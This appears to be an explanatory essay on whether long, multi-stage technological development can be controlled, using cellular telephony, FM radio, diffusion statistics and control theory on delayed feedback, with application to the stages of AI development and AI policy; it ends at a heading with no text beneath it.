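# Controlling long, multi-stage technological development, and which interventions still work for AI

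## What would it mean to control technological development?

Technological development is the process by which an idea becomes a widely used tool. Someone has the idea, and others build and test a prototype, get funding and permission for it, manufacture it and persuade people to buy it. Controlling this process means deliberately changing its outcome. Philosophers, historians and engineers have long disagreed about whether anyone can do this. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the question practical, because governments and companies must now decide which steps of its development, if any, to slow, forbid or redirect.

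*Delays in Technology Development* (Wierzbicki, 2008) counts fifty years between the principle of mobile telephony, which it traces to military work in the 1940s, and broad use in the 1990s. IEEE-USA InSight instead credits the idea of cellular service to D. H. Ring, who worked at AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, in 1947. Joel Engel, who joined the work at Bell Labs in 1967, writes in *The Early History of Cellular Telephone* that the idea has no identifiable beginning, because broadcasters had reused frequencies in distant cities since the earliest days of radio.

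The idea behind cellular telephones is simple. An older mobile telephone system had one powerful transmitter on a tall building, and each call occupied a channel across the whole region. Manhattan had three channels in the main band, so that band could carry only three calls at once. A cellular system divides the city into small areas, called cells, with weak transmitters, so the same channel can carry different calls a few miles apart. Switching equipment passes a call from cell to cell as the caller's car moves.

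The obvious candidate for who controlled the development of cellular telephones is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator that decides who may use which radio frequencies. After the Second World War, AT&T asked the FCC for a broad band of spectrum, but the FCC gave it to television. In 1968 the FCC noted that broadcasters were making little use of the band and reopened the question of who should have it. Davis's *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services* describes what followed. AT&T filed a full design in December 1971. Television stations fought to keep their channels, Motorola wanted the space for the private radio systems it sold, and small radio carriers went to court. The FCC rewrote its allocation in 1974, 1975 and 1982, and the first commercial system opened in Chicago on 13 October 1983.

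Yet Engel, who puts this delay at thirteen years, says it occurred only in the United States. AT&T's filing had placed the design in the public domain, and telephone companies in Japan and Scandinavia built on it and launched service first. The FCC also did not cause all of the delay. When Engel and two colleagues were designing the system in the late 1960s, existing electronics could not make a mobile radio switch among 800 channels, and the first microprocessors were still in the laboratory.

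### Five targets of control

So the answer depends on which aspect of the telephone one wanted to control. A technology has at least five: whether it arrives, when, in what order relative to other technologies, in what form, and how people use it.

Nobody in the American dispute could settle whether cellular telephones would exist, because foreign companies had the design. The FCC did settle when Americans could buy the service. It also settled an order, by putting new television channels ahead of telephones in the same band. (Order matters most where one technology protects people from another. Brakes are not much use if they arrive years after the engine.)

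Most of the dispute was about what form cellular service would take. In 1970 the FCC planned to give it 64 megahertz of spectrum, but by 1982 it had settled on two competing systems in each city, with 20 megahertz each. AT&T, which had reason to oppose the change, estimated that the smaller allocation raised the cost per user from about $650 to about $1,600, not including the unit in the car.

Questions of use came last. In 2008, Wierzbicki worried that an ambitious interior minister could use satellite positioning in mobile phones to watch a whole population. Customers would pay for the feature, and manufacturers were competing to improve it. He thought it might need legal safeguards. These could restrict what officials do with the data, which is control over use, or cap the device's accuracy, which is control over form.

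A policy can achieve one goal while failing at another, as the FCC's did. The FCC wanted competition, so to keep the telephone companies from gaining a head start, it held back their applications until it had chosen among the many radio carriers applying for each large city. Choosing took years, and the FCC eventually resorted to a lottery. It got two competitors per city, but late. Engel, who saw this from AT&T's side, finds it ironic that a policy meant to foster innovation delayed it for over a decade.

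The FCC's decisions caused that delay, but it is hard to call that control, since the FCC had not set out to keep cellular telephones from the public. A regulator that did want to keep them away would have succeeded in the United States but achieved almost nothing abroad. Any claim to control a technology therefore has to specify where the control applies as well as what it is meant to achieve.

People who argue about controlling AI often have different targets in mind, such as whether it arrives or how it is developed and used. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He called the progress of the underlying technology "inexorable", but said people can change the order in which they build things, the applications they choose and the details of the rollout.

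Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, concedes much less. *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago's reply to the company, published by the Cosmos Institute, lists its claims, including that "the tech tree is discovered, not forged" and that people do not control their technological trajectory. If the claim about the tree is right, nature fixes which inventions are possible and which depend on which. People then can't make an invention before the ones it depends on, but this doesn't determine when they will make it or which of two available branches they will pursue first. Drago accepts that technological forces are powerful but denies that they are the only forces.

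### Making tools, and the system around them

The word "technology" is part of the trouble, because its meaning has broadened. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner compared two editions of Webster's dictionary. The 1909 edition defined technology as systematic knowledge of the industrial arts, and the 1961 edition defined it as the totality of means by which a people provides itself with the objects of material culture. Winner thought even the later definition was too narrow for how people used the word. He proposed four separate terms: apparatus for devices, technique for skills and procedures, organization for arrangements such as factories and research teams, and network for large systems that link people and apparatus over long distances. The historian Leo Marx made a related complaint in a 2010 essay, writing that "Technology, as such, makes nothing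 happen" (quoted in Schneider, *Shells and peripherals*).

Wierzbicki draws one distinction, between what he calls technology proper, the human faculty of making tools, and the whole social and economic system of creating and using the products. Engel and his colleagues were doing technology proper when they worked out how close two cells could be and still share a channel. The system also included the FCC, the television stations, the courts and eventually the customers.

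Control means something different for tool-making than for the system. An engineer or her employer can abandon a design, but nobody has that kind of control over the system. Wierzbicki argues that the autonomous forces are in the system rather than in tool-making, and that the main one is "blind social fascination". Once a product is fashionable, its revenue pays for further development, which attracts more buyers. An engineer who thinks people obviously control technology may mean tool-making, while a philosopher who thinks they obviously don't may mean the system.

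Wierzbicki, an engineer, writes that if technology enslaves anyone, the bankers and managers who sell it are responsible. That division of responsibility is convenient for engineers, who settle much of a product's form before any banker sees it.

### Autonomy and determinism

People also use "technological determinism" for two different claims. One is that technology develops by its own logic, whatever people want. A clearer name for this is the autonomy of technology, though Winner uses "autonomous technology" more broadly, for any view that technology has somehow escaped human control. The other claim is that technology determines what society is like. Winner states its strong form as two hypotheses: that the technical base of a society is the fundamental condition affecting all its social patterns, and that technical change is the most important single source of social change.

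Either claim can be true without the other. A nation might choose freely to build railways and then find that they had changed its towns and its working day. An invention can also leave society unchanged. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy. The distinction matters for control because, if technology strongly shapes society and people can choose their technologies, that choice is one of their most powerful ways to shape society. If technology is autonomous, they don't have that choice.

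Jacques Ellul (1980) argued in *The Technological System* that technology is autonomous and "maps its own route". In his view, each technique adapts to other techniques before it adapts to any human need, and governments can only push in the same direction because they draw their power and advice from technicians. Ellul also thought the system lacked feedback, by which he meant correction at the source. When harm appears, people add a remedy and carry on. He gave the example of a cheap type of housing that builders had kept putting up for twenty years despite its disastrous social effects.

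Ellul did not think technology's autonomy was absolute. He compared it to the sovereignty of a state, which is real even though no state can do whatever it wants. He granted that a government can halt a technology, but only by ruining itself. This thesis is hard to test because Ellul also held that purely political decisions always cause disasters on the technical level. When a government does get its way, he therefore counts the result as a blunder, even if someone who wanted the restriction for other reasons would count it as a success.

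Winner took the idea less literally. He called it bizarre on its surface and wanted to know why so many intelligent people had believed it. He thought they were puzzled largely by the gap between what people intend when they apply a technology and its other effects. He also noted that the idea is a convenient excuse. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, blamed runaway technology for part of the regime's crimes.

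The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, asked separately whether technology follows a fixed sequence and whether it imposes a pattern on society. He offered three pieces of evidence for a fixed sequence: different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, technology seldom leaps ahead, and experts can predict its general direction decades in advance. He attributed these patterns to two constraints, the stock of knowledge and the skill of industry. James Watt, for example, needed to understand steam and to find someone who could make a cylinder that fitted its piston.

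Heilbroner called this argument plausible but not proven. Even if it holds, it limits control less than it seems to. Simultaneous discovery means that no single inventor can keep a technology from the world by staying silent, but a government, or several acting together, might still be able to. The speed of development can also vary even if the sequence is fixed. Heilbroner gave the example of interchangeable parts, which France and then England introduced first but which took root only in America, mainly because the government there supported them and labour was expensive.

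He accepted what William James had called "soft determinism" about technology's effect on society. He thought technology strongly influences how people organise work, and affects their politics much less predictably. He also thought determinism belonged to a period when market forces had unleashed technical change but the agencies that might guide it were still rudimentary. He concluded that the problem would last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967. On that reading, the lack of control is due to the state of institutions, which can change.

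Ellul took the holistic, or outside, view, judging control over technology by the whole process and its end results. The internal, or inside, view looks at each stage, at who decides there and what they can observe. Wierzbicki's thesis is that long delays make a process look uncontrollable from outside even when people can steer it from inside. Historians mostly work from the inside. According to the publisher's summary of Merritt Roe Smith's essay in *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), a collection that also reprints Heilbroner's essay, historians who have looked closely at where technologies come from generally regard them as social products, open to democratic control. The record of cellular telephony supports the claim that technologies are social products. The claim that they are open to democratic control needs more support, because people can together produce an outcome that none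 of them chose, as drivers do in a traffic jam.

### The stages of AI development

AI's path from idea to wide use starts with chips, the specialised processors that fill data centres. Chips supply computing power, or compute. Developers measure the compute used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability.

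In pre-training, the developer has a model repeatedly predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the errors. The weights contain what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it.

Post-training comes next and shapes how the model behaves. In a passage that Lockwood quotes, Amodei describes how Anthropic uses a central document of values and principles to guide the model through its training tasks. Much post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. This can make a model more capable as well as better behaved.

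Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it could help someone cause serious harm. Developers evaluate models both during and after training. Internal use begins when the developer's staff start using the model in their work, often before anyone outside has access. Release gives outsiders access. The developer can offer the model as a service on computers it controls, which lets it cut off a customer later, or publish the weights, after which nobody can recall the copies. Adoption is the slower process by which firms, governments and individuals make the model part of what they do. In Wierzbicki's terms, tool-making covers roughly the stages up to release and the wider system covers what follows, except that a developer can use a finished model internally to help build the next one.

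## Why does development with long delays look self-determining from outside?

Wierzbicki's answer comes from control engineering, which deals with keeping a process on course. In 1970 he published a mathematical condition for how best to control industrial processes that respond late to commands. When he turned to the philosophy of technology in 2008, he thought he recognised an ordinary process with long delays, which philosophers were observing from a poor vantage point. Wierzbicki (2015) revised the argument and added examples with dates in *Technen*, a book on the history of information technology.

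### Two kinds of delay

Delay here means the time between starting an activity and observing its results. Inertial delay comes from accumulation. A glass takes time to fill, but opening the tap further fills it sooner. Pure delay comes from transport. A suitcase on an airport conveyor belt takes a fixed time to reach the passenger waiting at the far end, and she can do nothing there to speed it up. While she waits, she doesn't know whether it has fallen off or someone else has taken it by mistake, and by the time she finds out, it is too late to do anything.

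Pure delay is the harder of the two to manage, as Wierzbicki explains in *Technen*. Controlling the water in the glass requires knowing only its present level, while controlling the suitcase requires knowing everything that has happened to it since it went onto the belt. Engineers therefore try to forecast what such a process will do, or to measure it somewhere before the end. The passenger can do the same by standing where she can see the bags come out, so that she can pick hers up if it falls off.

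In Wierzbicki's view, most critics of technology assess it only after it has spread through society, when their assessment can no longer change much. He wants them to assess it earlier in its development.

### Nine stages and two loops

To work out where upstream they should stand, Wierzbicki divided development into nine stages:

1. Motivation, which may be an inventor's creative urge or a social demand.
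2. Design or construction of a prototype.
3. Testing and evaluation.
4. Transfer from academic research to industry.
5. Design of a mass production process.
6. Promotion of demand before the product goes on sale.
7. Mass production and marketing.
8. Re-engineering in response to users' remarks.
9. Design of new versions.

The order of the stages is loose. Developers go back to earlier stages, skip some and run others at the same time. For example, companies have to start promoting demand while they are still preparing for mass production, because promotion may take longer.

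Designing the product takes little of the total time. Most of the delay comes from relations between people. University researchers mostly follow their own interests, while industrial teams work towards a group's purpose, so ideas move slowly from one to the other. Large firms with few competitors resist new standards to keep their market shares, and consumers distrust what they have not seen before. In *Technen*, Wierzbicki estimates that testing and modifying a product often takes several years and occasionally more than a dozen. He estimates that transfer to industry takes anything from a year or two to thirty years, and that market penetration typically takes about thirty.

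Wierzbicki's example of a very slow transfer is FM radio. Edwin Armstrong patented a frequency modulation system in 1934 and publicly demonstrated its much better sound the next year. The large radio corporations were promoting television, and FM would have forced them to change their equipment and plans, so they fought it. Some firms later adopted FM but ignored Armstrong's patents. He sued them, and in 1954 he killed himself. His widow won the last of the lawsuits in 1967, and FM came into universal use around 1970. Wierzbicki puts the delay at more than sixty years, but the earliest date he gives for the idea is 1922, which would make it about 48 years.

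He also describes two positive feedback loops, in which the results of an activity strengthen its causes. In the first, between technology and science, engineers' inventions raise questions for scientists, and engineers apply the theories that scientists produce. This loop is slow because each side takes years to respond to the other. In the second, the market loop, sales and further development drive each other. This loop barely moves while buyers distrust a product, but once the product becomes fashionable, it runs much faster than the loop with science. An outside observer therefore sees almost no change for decades and then a sudden surge, and neither seems to be under anyone's control.

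### The inference

Wierzbicki does not number the steps of his argument, but it goes roughly like this:

1. A technology passes through many stages, and the delays between the first idea and broad use can add up to fifty years.
2. A process with long delays appears to run by itself to anyone who watches only its final results.
3. Since Ellul, philosophers of technology have mostly watched only the final results.
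4. So technological development would appear to them to run by itself even if people were steering it.
5. People who work at particular stages get information long before the final results appear, and they can act on it.
6. So the process is controllable, and its appearance of running by itself is "only a matter of perspective".

Economists have measurements that bear on the first step. The weak point is the move from the fifth step to the sixth.

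### How long did past technologies take?

Besides mobile telephones and FM, Wierzbicki counts 26 years for transistors, which he says military use accelerated, 42 for digital computers and about 50 for digital television. He chose these famous cases himself. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, took a more systematic approach, estimating when 15 major technologies, from steamships to the internet, arrived in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

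Comin and Hobijn inferred most arrival dates from later growth, using annual figures such as the tonnage of a country's merchant ships or its number of telephones. In their model, after adjusting for national income, use grows steeply just after a technology arrives and then more slowly, so a curve that is still flattening quickly suggests a recent arrival. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, and the method puts the adoption of steam and motor ships at 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. In their 2008 draft, where the average lag was 47 years and the median 35, they discarded about a third of their estimates, mostly because these implied adoption more than ten years before the technology was invented. The averages are informative, but the date for any single country is unreliable.

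An average of 45 years looks like confirmation of Wierzbicki's fifty, but the agreement is partly luck. He counts from the first idea to broad use, usually in a leading country. Comin and Hobijn count from invention to first arrival in an average country, and their average includes poor countries that a technology reached very late. A great deal also depends on when one starts the clock. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the same kind of estimate to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. For three technologies that Wierzbicki also discusses, their figures look nothing like his:

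| Technology | Wierzbicki's count | Years | Invention date in Fink and colleagues | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile telephones | 1943 to the 1990s | about 50 | 1973 | 14 |
| Computers | Konrad Zuse's patent to the Apple II | 42 | 1973 (personal computers) | 14 |
| Web and internet | Vannevar Bush's 1945 paper to Tim Berners-Lee's web | 47 | 1983 (internet) | 6 |

Both sets of dates are valid. They differ because Wierzbicki includes the decades in which an idea had no usable product, while the economists leave most of them out.

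The economists also found that lags have shrunk. In Comin and Hobijn's draft, technologies invented ten years later had average lags 4.3 years shorter. Lags fell about as fast before 1950 as after it, so computers did not start the decline. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. Fink and colleagues estimate average lags ranging from 117 years for mechanical spindles, which date from 1779, to 2 years for 4G mobile networks. On their overall trend, a technology that came a century later took about a third as long to arrive.

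Wierzbicki, who called the idea of shortening lags wishful thinking, seems to be wrong about the time from invention to arrival, though he has a partial defence. He granted that software speeds up everyday innovations, such as new phone functions, and denied only that it speeds up breakthroughs. 4G is an upgrade to an existing kind of network, and Fink and colleagues count everyone its signal covers, whether or not they use it. It also could not have shown a forty-year lag, because it began in 2009 and the data stop in 2023. Some recent technologies were slow to arrive, taking 56 years for solar power and 37 for electric cars. But it is hard to describe personal computers or the internet as everyday innovations. Wierzbicki may still be right about the time from an idea to its first working product, which none of these studies measured.

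Differences between countries matter at least as much for the question of control. Comin and Hobijn attribute 54% of the variation in lags to differences between technologies and 18% to differences between countries. Japan adopted steam and motor ships about as late as Latin America did, but it caught up after the Meiji restoration, the change of regime in the 1860s that set off its industrialisation. Its lags for technologies from later in the century were similar to those of other industrial countries. If the timing of adoption depended only on the technology, a change of regime shouldn't have made much difference.

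A technology's arrival also doesn't determine how much people will use it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) models the date of arrival and the intensity of use as separate quantities for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Following that approach, Fink and colleagues found that developing economies used technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced economies.

All this evidence is biased toward technologies that succeeded. Fink and colleagues deliberately chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, and every example on Wierzbicki's list eventually succeeded too. Wierzbicki says engineers often drop designs after testing, and those designs leave no adoption curve. This gives him a further reason, unrelated to delay, to distrust the view from outside. It also means that adoption lags can't be used to estimate how often people stop a technology,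 because they only measure how long the remaining technologies took to spread.

### Who can steer, and would they want to?

The first four steps of the argument are reasonably sound. They show that a technology's appearing uncontrolled is weak evidence that it is uncontrollable, since development with long delays would look much the same whether or not anyone could control it. But this removes only one reason for believing that technology is autonomous. Ellul's other reasons, such as governments' dependence on technicians, could apply equally to a technology that took five years to spread.

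The sixth step does not follow from the fifth alone. The passenger who moves along the conveyor belt gets her suitcase back because she can see it, can reach it and wants it. Behind a glass wall, she would only learn the bad news sooner. Moving upstream gives a critic information, but whether it gives her any influence depends on who is in charge there and what they want.

People inside the development of FM radio, for example, plainly controlled it. The radio corporations had the means to hold FM back and did so for decades to protect their plans for television. Armstrong wanted FM to spread but lacked the means to make that happen. So the process was controllable in Wierzbicki's sense, but this didn't help Armstrong, or listeners who would have liked better sound.

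Engineers are in the best position to see what is coming and may have the means to stop it, but they may also be the least inclined to do so. Wierzbicki thinks the joy of creation drives the early stages of development, and in *Technen* he admits that this can be dangerous. He recalls colleagues who took up the problem of building a pilotless aircraft simply as a challenge. He says such people may underestimate what greedy managers or ambitious politicians will do with the result. Even if one team stops, a competitor may carry on.

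Wierzbicki's concession that "blind social fascination" is an autonomous force is a bigger problem for his argument. His conclusion covers the whole process, but the last three of his nine stages take place in the market. If the market loop is autonomous once it gets going, development at that point really is self-determining and doesn't just look that way from outside. In *Technen* he even suggests that such runaway loops may lead civilisations to destroy themselves, which might explain why nobody has answered our radio signals. His argument supports only the narrower claim that people may be able to steer a technology before it becomes fashionable, and that claim depends heavily on the early stages.

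Unfortunately, *Technen* also suggests that the early stages are the hardest to control. It classifies the years spent improving an invention and making it cheaper as pure delay, and the years of market spread as inertial delay. While a product spreads, its makers respond to users' comments. Before that, according to *Technen*, they follow a vision that is usually deeply individual, which is much harder to control.

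The classification looks mistaken by his own definitions, because he says that military use accelerated the transistor, and a delay that effort can shorten is inertial. Those years feel like pure delay to a customer, who can only wait for a product, but whoever funds the laboratory can influence how long they last. This helps his thesis, because the process then contains less pure delay than he supposed, though how much control a given delay leaves is a mathematical question.

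### Entering at testing and promotion

Wierzbicki advises outside critics to enter at stage 3, testing, and stage 6, the promotion of demand. He accepts that they can hardly help conceive the idea or build the prototype. Testing starts early, and the people who do it are already looking for faults. Car makers crash their own cars to find the limits of safe use, so a critic who asks what else could go wrong is doing the same kind of work.

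Intervening in promotion is more awkward. Promotion is the last stage before the market loop can take off, so it is a sensible place to intervene if fascination is the danger. But the marketing staff are there to create that fascination, and a critic among them would be working against their purpose. Wierzbicki proposes that software developers invite philosophers to take part in evaluation, but developers can ignore the philosophers or stop inviting them. The philosophers would have more effect if a product needed their approval, or if they could report to a regulator with the power to delay it.

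Early observation also helps only if people can forecast from what they see, and one of Wierzbicki's own examples is discouraging. A Japanese foresight exercise tried to predict how quickly households would buy small fax machines. The participants had doubts and predicted slower adoption than colour television had seen. Sales took off about ten years later than they predicted and then rose faster than they predicted.

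### A belief that sustains itself

Wierzbicki thinks the belief that technology can't be controlled reinforces itself, because people who don't study the details of a slow process will think nobody can control it, and will then see no point in studying the details. His main example is the philosopher Carl Mitcham, who warned against "becoming mired in the specialized details of technology". But Mitcham's stated reason was that the details obscure how technology relates to the rest of human life, which one can believe without thinking that technology is out of control.

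Engineers can fall into the opposite habit. An engineer who makes decisions all day at one stage of development sees choices everywhere, and may never check whether anyone wanted the combined result.

The belief would matter far more if governments held it. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines three texts about AI. In the first, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects superhuman AI to wipe out humanity unless governments halt or strictly control its development. In the second, a manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen wants faster technological progress and less regulation. The third is from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which is concerned with harm to marginalised communities. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the author's preferred remedy, and that such stories narrow the range of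 policies governments consider.

Saying that an outcome is fixed unless we act implies that action could change it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, calls for an international off switch, which assumes that control is possible. Oldenburg and Papyshev also find deterministic assumptions in the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems into risk categories in advance, and in the American executive order of 2023, which used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to trigger regulation. These policies may rest on poor assumptions about risk, but both are attempts at control. The American order of 2025 on removing barriers to AI leadership supports their case better. They read it as treating AI progress as inevitable and regulation as a possible hindrance.

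They also report a study by Bareis and Katzenbach of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive, and concluded that this called for leadership and intervention. The study describes a lock-in, in which governments come under pressure to earn a return on money already invested and to keep their promises. Unlike Wierzbicki's philosophers, who believed that technology was uncontrollable and kept away from it, these governments believed that AI was inevitable and put money into it, which would help to make the belief come true.

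Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest that later researchers interview the people involved. For now, the evidence that these beliefs constrain governments is mostly that government documents resemble what advocates write. Officials who wanted AI for other reasons, such as economic growth or military strength, might have produced much the same documents.

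## How much control do delays leave?

Most devices that engineers build to keep a process on course use feedback. They measure how far the process is from its target, act to reduce the difference, and measure again. A thermostat does this with room temperature, and a person in the shower does it with the tap. If a long pipe separates the tap from the shower head, she turns the tap towards hot, feels no change, turns it further and burns herself. Then she turns it back too far and the water gets too cold. She has full control of the tap, but she overcorrects because she is reacting to water that left it some time ago.

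Control depends on the loop delay, which is the total time from an event to the effect of the response, including the time it takes to notice the event and decide what to do. How much control a given loop delay leaves depends on how strong the response is and whether the problem grows in the meantime.

### A shortage of doctors

Suppose a country is short of 1,000 doctors, and each year the government adds a fixed fraction k of the shortage. If it could count vacancies and fill them at once, the shortage would shrink smoothly. But counting vacancies, funding places at medical schools and training students all take time, so the doctors who start work today match the shortage of τ years ago (τ is the Greek letter tau). If x is the shortage at time t, then

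dx/dt = −k · x(t − τ)

The left side is the rate at which the shortage changes. A surplus counts as a negative shortage, and the government reduces it by the same rule.

The outcome depends only on the product kτ. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, sets out the cases. If kτ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37, the shortage shrinks to zero without overshooting. Between 0.37 and π/2, or about 1.57, it overshoots into a surplus and swings back and forth, but the swings die out. Above 1.57, each swing is larger than the last. For loop delays of ten years and one year, the numbers are as follows:

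| | Loop delay of 10 years | Loop delay of 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest response without overshoot | 3.7% of the shortage per year | 37% per year |
| Response beyond which the swings grow | 16% per year | 157% per year |
| Time to remove 90% of the shortage at the strongest response without overshoot | about 36 years | about 3.6 years |

(A rate above 100% a year only means that the government would fill the gap in less than a year.)

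At the strongest response without overshoot, the error eventually shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, per loop delay. It shrinks more slowly at first, so removing 90% of it takes 3.6 delays. A government can respond more strongly and reach zero sooner, but it will then overshoot, and the swings will die out more slowly than the steady decline would have. In the long run, no response of this kind shrinks the error by more than a factor of e per delay.

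Suppose the government ignores this and adds a fifth of the shortage each year, with a delay of ten years. The shortage is gone after five years, but the doctors the government decided to train when it was 1,000 short keep arriving at the same rate until year 10, when there are 1,000 too many. The surplus peaks at 1,500 in year 15. The government's reaction to the surplus then produces a shortage of almost 2,100 in year 34. If the government could recruit trained doctors from abroad within a year, the same policy would remove 90% of the shortage in about nine years and never overshoot.

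The same threshold also appears in models of policy. *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) derives it for restrictions on movement, which destabilise an epidemic if the feedback delay is too long compared with the time people stay infectious. *A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (2026) applies it to whole societies, where an institution that would have calmed a crisis can cause swings if it responds too late. Neither theorem shows that real institutions respond in proportion to a measured error.

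Real delays also vary. Some students qualify in six years and others in twelve. This variation helps in one respect, because Bernard and Crauste (2014) proved in *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* that a loop that is stable with a single fixed delay is also stable with any spread of delays that has the same average.

The fixed delay in the equation is Wierzbicki's pure delay, the conveyor belt. With an inertial delay from a single stage of accumulation, the system starts to overshoot at a slightly lower kτ, 0.25, but the swings always die out, however strong the response. This advantage mostly disappears with many stages. With nine equal stages, the swings die out only if kτ is below about 1.82, not much above the limit of 1.57 for a conveyor belt. Wierzbicki's nine stages of development are far from equal, but someone waiting at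 the end of them can treat the whole chain as nearly a pure delay.

### When the problem grows by itself

A shortage of doctors stays put until someone acts. An epidemic in its early stages grows in proportion to its size, as some measures of AI capability have done. If the error grows by itself at rate a, the equation becomes

dx/dt = a · x(t) − k · x(t − τ)

The response must now outpace the growth, so its strength k must be larger than the growth rate a. But if k is too large, the swings grow. A longer delay τ lowers the upper limit on k, and the two limits meet when aτ equals 1. Beyond that point, no response proportional to the error can stabilise the process.

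The proof starts at the upper limit, where the error swings with constant size at some frequency ω. Substituting this into the equation gives a = k cos(ωτ) and ω = k sin(ωτ), so tan(ωτ) = ω/a. The tangent of an acute angle is larger than the angle, so ω/a > ωτ, and therefore aτ < 1. The stability condition in *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) gives the same limit. A process that grows at rate a doubles every 0.69/a years, so the loop delay has to be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times.

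If a problem doubles every year and the loop delay is three months, any k between about 0.7 and 5.9 per year will stabilise it, so the strongest workable response is about eight times the weakest. With a delay of one year, k has to lie between about 0.7 and 1.2, and with a delay of a year and a half, no value of k works. So well before the delay makes control impossible, control requires knowing the strength of the response very precisely. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018) points out that a process that settles down by itself has no such limit on delay, because it stays stable even if the controller does nothing.

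The simplest controller responds in proportion to the error. One that also responds to how fast the error is changing, or takes account of its own earlier actions, can stabilise some processes with delays longer than 1.44 doubling times, but it is less robust. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) shows that with any controller of the standard linear type, measurement errors reappear in the process multiplied, in the worst case, by at least e^(aτ), the factor by which the process grows by itself during one loop delay. The multiplier is therefore at least 2 for a delay of one doubling time, 8 for three and 32 for five.

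Their example is balancing a stick upright on one's hand, which is easier with a long stick because a short one falls faster. The person's loop delay is about 0.3 seconds, most of it due to vision. With their figures for the arm and the stick, the formula gives a multiplier of at least 2.6 for a stick 1.5 metres long and at least 6.7 for one a quarter as long. Better technique can't lower these minimums, because a controller that damps wobbles more firmly at one speed has to amplify them at another, which engineers call the waterbed effect.

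Engineers therefore want the delay to be far shorter than 1.44 doubling times. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?*, required a feedback policy that never more than doubles the effect of a disturbance, which limits the loop delay to less than 0.225 doubling times. He fitted a simple model to the outbreaks of early 2020 in China, Italy, France and Britain. New restrictions took 9 to 12 days to show up in the reported cases, while infections were doubling every four to six days even after their growth had begun to slow. The delay was roughly eight to twelve times the 0.225 limit.

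Casella concluded that governments could hold the epidemic at a manageable level by adjusting restrictions to the daily figures only if each infected person was passing the virus to fewer than about 1.1 others. Halving the delay would raise that threshold only to 1.2. He admits that no theorem rules out every other feedback policy, so these thresholds are a benchmark. But they already assume that the government knows the effect of its own measures, and one estimate he cites for the effect of a lockdown on transmission ranged from 10% to 80%.

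### Ways around a delay

Measuring earlier helps most when noticing the problem is the slow part of the loop. Suppose the ten-year delay for doctors consists of two years to notice the shortage, one to decide and seven to train students. Perfect early measurement removes the first two years, which raises the strongest response without overshoot only from 3.7% to 4.6% a year. If noticing took seven years and training took two, early measurement would raise it to 12%. Early measurement doesn't shorten the time between an action and its effect. After a ban on selling a product, for example, the units already sold stay in use until they wear out, however early someone spotted the problem.

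Control also depends on what is measured. Leong and Doyle note that balancing the stick while seeing only a low point on it is harder than balancing a much shorter stick while watching its tip. At certain points, the stick can look still while it is moving. An early indicator of a technology's effects could mislead in the same way, by staying steady while the effects change.

When the delay comes after an action, it helps to predict the action's effects before they appear. The government can't train doctors much faster, but it can count the students. If 1,000 are already in medical school, it doesn't need to add more to fill a shortage of 1,000. Engineers do this systematically with the Smith predictor, a design from the 1950s. The controller runs a model alongside the real process to predict what the actions already taken will do, and responds to that predicted state instead of the latest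 measurement. When the real results come in, the controller compares them with what the model had predicted for that moment and corrects for the difference.

With an accurate model, the controller can respond much more strongly without causing swings, though every result still arrives after the full delay. If the model is wrong, for example because a third of the students drop out, a strong response can bring the swings back. The original design also fails on processes that grow by themselves, so those need modified versions.

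Planners can also act on a forecast, before any error appears. A government that knows the ages of its doctors can predict a wave of retirements and expand its medical schools ten years ahead. Because this method doesn't react to past errors, it can't cause swings, but it also can't correct a bad forecast. Engineers therefore usually combine it with feedback.

Acting in advance against a growing problem also means that a rough action can be enough if it is strong. The delays that ruled out fine adjustment in 2020 did not stop lockdowns from working, because a lockdown only had to turn growth into decline. Casella estimates that Italy's restrictions cut the number of people each case infected from 4.0 to 0.82. Britain's restrictions cut it to 0.97, just below the level of 1 at which cases stop growing.

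But such an action has to come early. After Italy locked down, active reported cases kept rising until they reached eight times their level on the day of the decision. About 4% of active cases in Italy needed intensive care, so 25,000 cases would fill 1,000 intensive care beds. Allowing for the eightfold rise, a government with that many beds has to act at about 3,100 cases, when roughly seven beds in eight are still empty. Casella suspects that politicians without mathematical training find this hard to grasp and may realise it only when it is too late.

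### The beer game

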